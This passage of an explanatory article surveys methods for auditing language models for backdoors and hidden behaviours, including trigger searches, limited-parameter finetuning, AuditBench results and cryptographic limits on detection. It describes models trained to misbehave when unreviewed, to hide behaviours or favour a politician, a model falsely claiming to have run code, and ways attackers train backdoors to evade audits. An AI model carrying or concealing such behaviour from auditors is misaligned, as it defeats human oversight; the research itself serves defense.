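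Hasan and Hossain also identified the backdoors by keywords in the replies, which caused two false positives on the clean version of Llama-3.2. In one, the model had only listed surveillance cameras as a use of AI. An auditor who treats any hit as a warning would have flagged one of the six clean models. Stopping after four steps removes both false positives and still catches the same five backdoored models, but Hasan and Hossain found this cutoff using the same results.

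### Teaching the model the behavior it may already have

An auditor who suspects a particular behavior can try to teach it to the model and see how easily the model learns it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a LoRA adapter on blatant examples of the behavior, but usually update only a random 3% to 25% of the adapter's parameters. A model that already has the behavior should learn to show it openly with fewer changes than one that doesn't.

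The five-input network shows why limiting the changes might help. Suppose an auditor trains it to add 5 to the output whenever x2 is 1. The network with the dormant rule only needs the bias of h2 to rise from −1 to 0. In the version without the rule, h2 has an output weight of 0, which would have to rise to 5 as well. If only the bias can change, the first network can learn the behavior and the second can't. If everything can change, both can learn it and the difference disappears. (Gradient training might not find this change in the toy network, because h2 is off and a ReLU that is off has no gradient. The smoother activation functions in current models usually leave some gradient.)

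Kane and colleagues made five models that misbehave only when told in their instructions that nobody will review their replies. The behaviors included agreeing with bad reasoning and failing to mention obvious dangers. Ten standard tricks for drawing out hidden behavior worked equally often on these models and on clean controls. But after Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters for 100 steps, all five models showed their behavior more strongly than the controls did.

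The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. The training examples only had to be related to the hidden behavior. For a model skeptical of AI laws, for example, they showed an assistant dismissing internal safety checks. But Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their behavior clearly, so others might be harder to distinguish.

They also tested behaviors that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it didn't run, and an earlier large search had found prompts that cause this. When only 5% of the parameters could change, the model reached 64% of the score it got when all of them could. For two behaviors that the search had not found, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, it reached 0%. This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because false claims about code may be easier to learn than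 behaviors that safety training discourages. Testing another model on the same examples helps rule this out. Kane and colleagues did this in their study of apparent emotional distress in Gemma3-27b-it. Gemma recovered its full level of distress with 15% to 25% of the parameters, and two other models didn't.

The auditor needs examples of every behavior worth checking, and a positive result doesn't reveal the trigger. Kane and colleagues haven't established error rates or compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

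### Comparing tools on the same hidden behaviors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 sets of tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors and trained not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
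|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reading transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The first three tools barely helped when the agent had to write its own prompts, so most of the gain came from the variety of prompts the helper model supplied. White-box tools, which can access the model's internals, did worse than these three overall. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it on models trained more strongly not to confess. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

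All five white-box tools read or changed activations, so the comparison didn't test static weight analysis. Two later methods have done better on the benchmark. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report what they have learned, and it outperformed all the black-box and white-box tools it was compared with. LoRAcles, which interpret an adapter's weights, have the best results so far. So the original ranking of black-box tools above white-box tools doesn't show that running a model generally works better than reading its weights.

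AuditBench also isn't mainly a test of secret triggers, since some of its models flatter the user or promote themselves in ways that ordinary chat can reveal. A closer test of an unknown trigger is a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and no white-box tool helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger it had learned in training. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

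### If ordinary outputs don't change

Suppose an attacker makes a model whose outputs exactly match those of a clean model unless the trigger is present. Comparing the two models' outputs on ordinary prompts would then show no difference. Self-feeding would produce the same conversations as the clean model, and would reach the trigger only if the clean model happened to write it. Microsoft's scanner would also get no useful output, because its opening prompt doesn't contain the trigger and the model would continue it as a clean one does.

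Comparing activations could still work, because two models can give the same output while differing inside. But an attacker can train against this too, though doing so sometimes weakens the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues penalized their models for any difference from the original, in both activations and outputs, on inputs without the trigger. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative often survived. Their triggers worked about 68% of the time, excluding a group of models that the training had ruined. Backdoors against refusal mostly failed, with an average success rate of 9%, compared with 39% without the penalty. Haselhorst and colleagues likewise report that an attacker couldn't hide from their method without weakening the backdoor.

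Two of the methods don't depend on leaks. Testing tokens one at a time would find a one-token trigger if the auditor measures the right behavior. Limited-parameter fine-tuning could also work, since two models with the same outputs can learn at different speeds, but the auditor has to suspect the behavior first. Knowing what to look for also matters in ordinary questioning. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favor one politician in narrow circumstances, and five standard questioning techniques did not expose this until the auditor knew which politician to ask about.

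Reading the weights does not depend on leaks in the model's outputs, but an attacker can adapt to it too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read one of a trigger's tokens from the weights without running the model, and finds that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it during training without weakening the backdoor.

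## Are there hidden behaviors that neither kind of method can be guaranteed to find?

Testing can't guarantee that a model has no hidden behavior unless it covers every possible input. If a model behaves well on a million randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about three in a million prompts of the same kind. At a billion prompts a day, that could still mean 3,000 daily failures. The estimate also doesn't apply to an attacker who knows the trigger, because the attacker's prompts aren't random.

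Software engineers have the same problem with ordinary programs. Testing can prove that a program has a fault, but not that it has none, however many tests the program passes. Sound static analysis works from the code to compute a set of results that is certain to include everything the program can produce. If the set contains nothing bad, the program is safe on every input. The set usually also includes results that the program can't produce, so the analysis can raise false alarms.

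Bounding the units of the five-input network was a sound analysis and gave exact answers, but it won't do so in every network. Let u = x and v = x, where x is between 0 and 1, and let a later unit compute ReLU(u − v − 0.5). Taken separately, u could be 1 and v could be 0, so the later unit's upper bound is 0.5. But u and v are always equal, so the unit never activates. The solver that Serra and colleagues used to find dead units accounts for such dependencies, but only in small networks.

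Most static weight analysis isn't sound in this sense. Neither ranking neurons by size nor listing singular vectors can rule a behavior out.

### Backdoors that no feasible audit can find

Some backdoors cannot be found by any audit that uses a realistic amount of computing. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

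If the bank can only query the classifier, the company can hide such a backdoor in any model. Without the key, even someone who can query both the backdoored classifier and the original can't feasibly find an input on which they differ, so an output comparison like Bulut's would find no difference. This result doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is invisible in the weights, so an auditor who can read them might still notice something odd.

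Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some simple training methods, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. In these methods, a layer of random weights stays fixed and training fits only what comes after it. The proof covers static weight analysis, data-dependent attribution and any combination of the two, because someone who has the weights can run any of them.

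Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. The results don't apply to an auditor with unlimited computing power.

A bank could try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not work, since some of these backdoors survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work only if the bank knows roughly how much the company alters the inputs.

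### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

Because finding a backdoor in advance can be impossible, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an easier task, in which the defender only has to recognize the trigger when someone uses it. They define it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
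2. Chance picks one input from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker makes an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description. The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who chose it could make the two cases look identical.

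With unlimited computing, the outcome depends on how flexible the class of possible functions is, as measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every combination of yes and no answers. The defender trains new functions on random examples labeled by the suspect function, then checks whether most of the new functions agree with it on the suspicious input. If the backdoor is rare, its altered answers are unlikely to be among the examples. The defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, so rare backdoors are easier to recognize, although they are harder to find by testing.

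A defender with limited computing power can still win for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But Christiano and colleagues proved, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defense exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, because an attacker can use such circuits to scramble a function so thoroughly that the defender can learn nothing useful from its description.

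Looking inside works very well for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible endpoints and the backdoor changes at most one input in a trillion. If the trigger reached its answer after only a few questions in both the original and the altered tree, many other inputs would take the same paths and their answers would change too. The two paths must therefore have at least 40 questions between them, since 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. A random input gets 20 or more questions at most 0.1% of the time (1,000 / 2²⁰). The defender can therefore count the questions and raise an alarm at 20, with an error rate of at most 0.1% whether or not the tree has a backdoor.

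This defense uses only the tree's structure and a single input. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defenses in richer models but have few examples. One obstacle is that a backdoor can work without a dormant part. They describe a logical formula that gives the wrong answer on exactly one input, yet every gate in it regularly receives every combination of signals, so an auditor looking for rarely used gates would find none.

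### Why ordinary models may be easier to audit

These theorems show that an attacker can build a backdoor that defeats every efficient audit, but not that ordinary training produces one. The result about visible weights covers a narrow family of training methods, which doesn't include the usual training of transformers. Christiano and colleagues think their construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary training, though they find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also point out that an auditor may have the training data and a record of the training process, which their game doesn't give the defender.

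Poisoning the training data is the most common way to plant a backdoor, but it has a limit. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can affect training only through the labels of the examples. If that training teaches the model to recognize the trigger, a defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, so the attack fails.

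Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together when the key was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard to learn.

However, the defender in this argument already has inputs labeled as triggers or non-triggers, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger does not have. The argument also does not cover attackers who write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training. Still, most of the detectors and scanners discussed earlier were tested on backdoors created by training on poisoned examples, and none of these theorems implies that such backdoors are undetectable.

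### Circuits for one input and for every input

Even without an attacker, finding the parts responsible for a behavior can be very hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) showed that for MLPs, finding a circuit of limited size that reproduces the network's output on one given input is NP-complete. No known algorithm always solves such problems quickly, but checking a proposed circuit takes only one run.

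Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input belongs to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is even harder. Just verifying a proposed circuit may require showing that it agrees with the network on every input, and 100 on/off inputs have about 10³⁰ possible combinations. An auditor needs this kind of circuit, though. In the five-input network, h1 alone is a perfect circuit for ordinary data, but a circuit for all 32 inputs has to include the dormant h2.

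Adolfi and colleagues found that many versions of the problem are hard even to approximate. These are worst-case results, so the problem could be much easier for a particular trained network.

An easier goal is to find a circuit with at least one unit it can't do without, though it may also contain many useless ones. If you delete a network's units one at a time in a fixed order, the output matches the original at the start but not at the end, so at some point deleting a single unit breaks the match. The units left just before that deletion form the circuit. A binary search finds such a point in about 10 checks for 1,000 units, but if the circuit has to match on every input, each check is itself a hard problem.

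For small networks, software verifiers can do these checks over a limited region of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join a network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. On four small image models, when they chose circuits by checking sampled images, only 9.5% to 46.5%, depending on the model, had outputs that stayed close to the network's throughout the region around those images. All the circuits chosen with the verifier did, and they were only slightly larger. But the average search with the verifier took between 3 and 50 minutes, compared with less than a second for sampling.

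This guarantee covers only slight variations of images the researchers already had, so it doesn't rule out a trigger that looks nothing like them. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

### Proving how accurate a small transformer is

Understanding how a model works can make a proof about all its inputs much shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. There are 16.8 million possible input sequences, few enough to test each model on all of them.

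In these models, the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. The SVD of the matrix that sets attention between tokens makes this easy to see, because the largest singular value is about 600 times the next.

The researchers used this explanation to avoid checking every sequence. Attention takes a weighted average over the four positions, so if the model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. Shorter proofs replace parts of the calculation with simple approximations and assume that whatever the explanation leaves out always causes the largest possible error.

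| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also use the explanation of attention | 70.2% | 2 million |

The method gives a valid lower bound for any model with this architecture, so a mistaken explanation makes the bound weaker but not false. The proofs don't need a sample of data, but they assume that every sequence is equally likely.

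A model with a guarantee of high accuracy can still contain a backdoor. A guarantee of 95.31% means the model could be wrong on up to about 787,000 sequences, and a backdoor might need only one as its trigger. The same approach can prove statements about other measures, such as how often the model avoids a forbidden output. But proving that the model never produces that output would require a bound of exactly 100%, and the shorter proofs all lose some accuracy.

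Larger models would make the bounds looser. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the errors were small. But to prove a bound on the total error, they had to assume the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers, and suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens instead of proofs about the worst case.

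### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

An estimate of how often a model produces some output is weaker than a proof, but it can cover events that a test would almost certainly miss. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such estimates on transformers with one, two and four layers, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They used eight input distributions, such as random Python tokens ending in a colon, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion runs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

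Importance sampling makes the rare output more common in the samples and then corrects the estimate for this. Suppose a model gives the output only when the input contains a token with a probability of one in a million. If we include that token in half of our samples, half of them will produce the output. We then count each of these as 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002 of an occurrence, so the average is the correct one in a million. Wu and Hilton use gradients to choose which tokens to make more common.

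Activation extrapolation estimates how often a model produces a particular output without searching for inputs that cause it. Its best version runs the model on ordinary samples and splits each final activation into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder. It then combines every component with every remainder, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and uses the unembedding matrix to count how many would produce the output. The calculation assumes that the component and the remainder vary independently.

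Importance sampling was more accurate overall than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Extrapolation could still be useful where no search can succeed. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a particular output would be infeasible, but we could estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with

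loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. Many estimates were exactly zero, for which the loss is infinite, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities. An auditor couldn't do that, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

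Parulekar and Liu's scoring rule stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Their new estimator breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, a probability of one in 100 million can be split into eight successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method selects the activations closest to producing the output, copies them, and varies the copies while keeping them similar to ordinary activations.

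When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this estimator beat extrapolation in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor worried about catastrophic failures might prefer that bias.

All these methods need a distribution of inputs that includes the trigger. Wu and Hilton suggest making it wide enough to give some probability to anything the model could receive in use, but the probabilities then become extremely small. If all 48,262 tokens were equally likely, even a particular pair at a fixed position would appear only about four times in 10 billion inputs, which is below the range they tested.

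Extrapolation also has to assume that the rare output comes from an unusual combination of things the model already does. In the five-input network, the output on ordinary data is always 0 or 1, so an estimate based on those values would put the chance of a 5 at zero.
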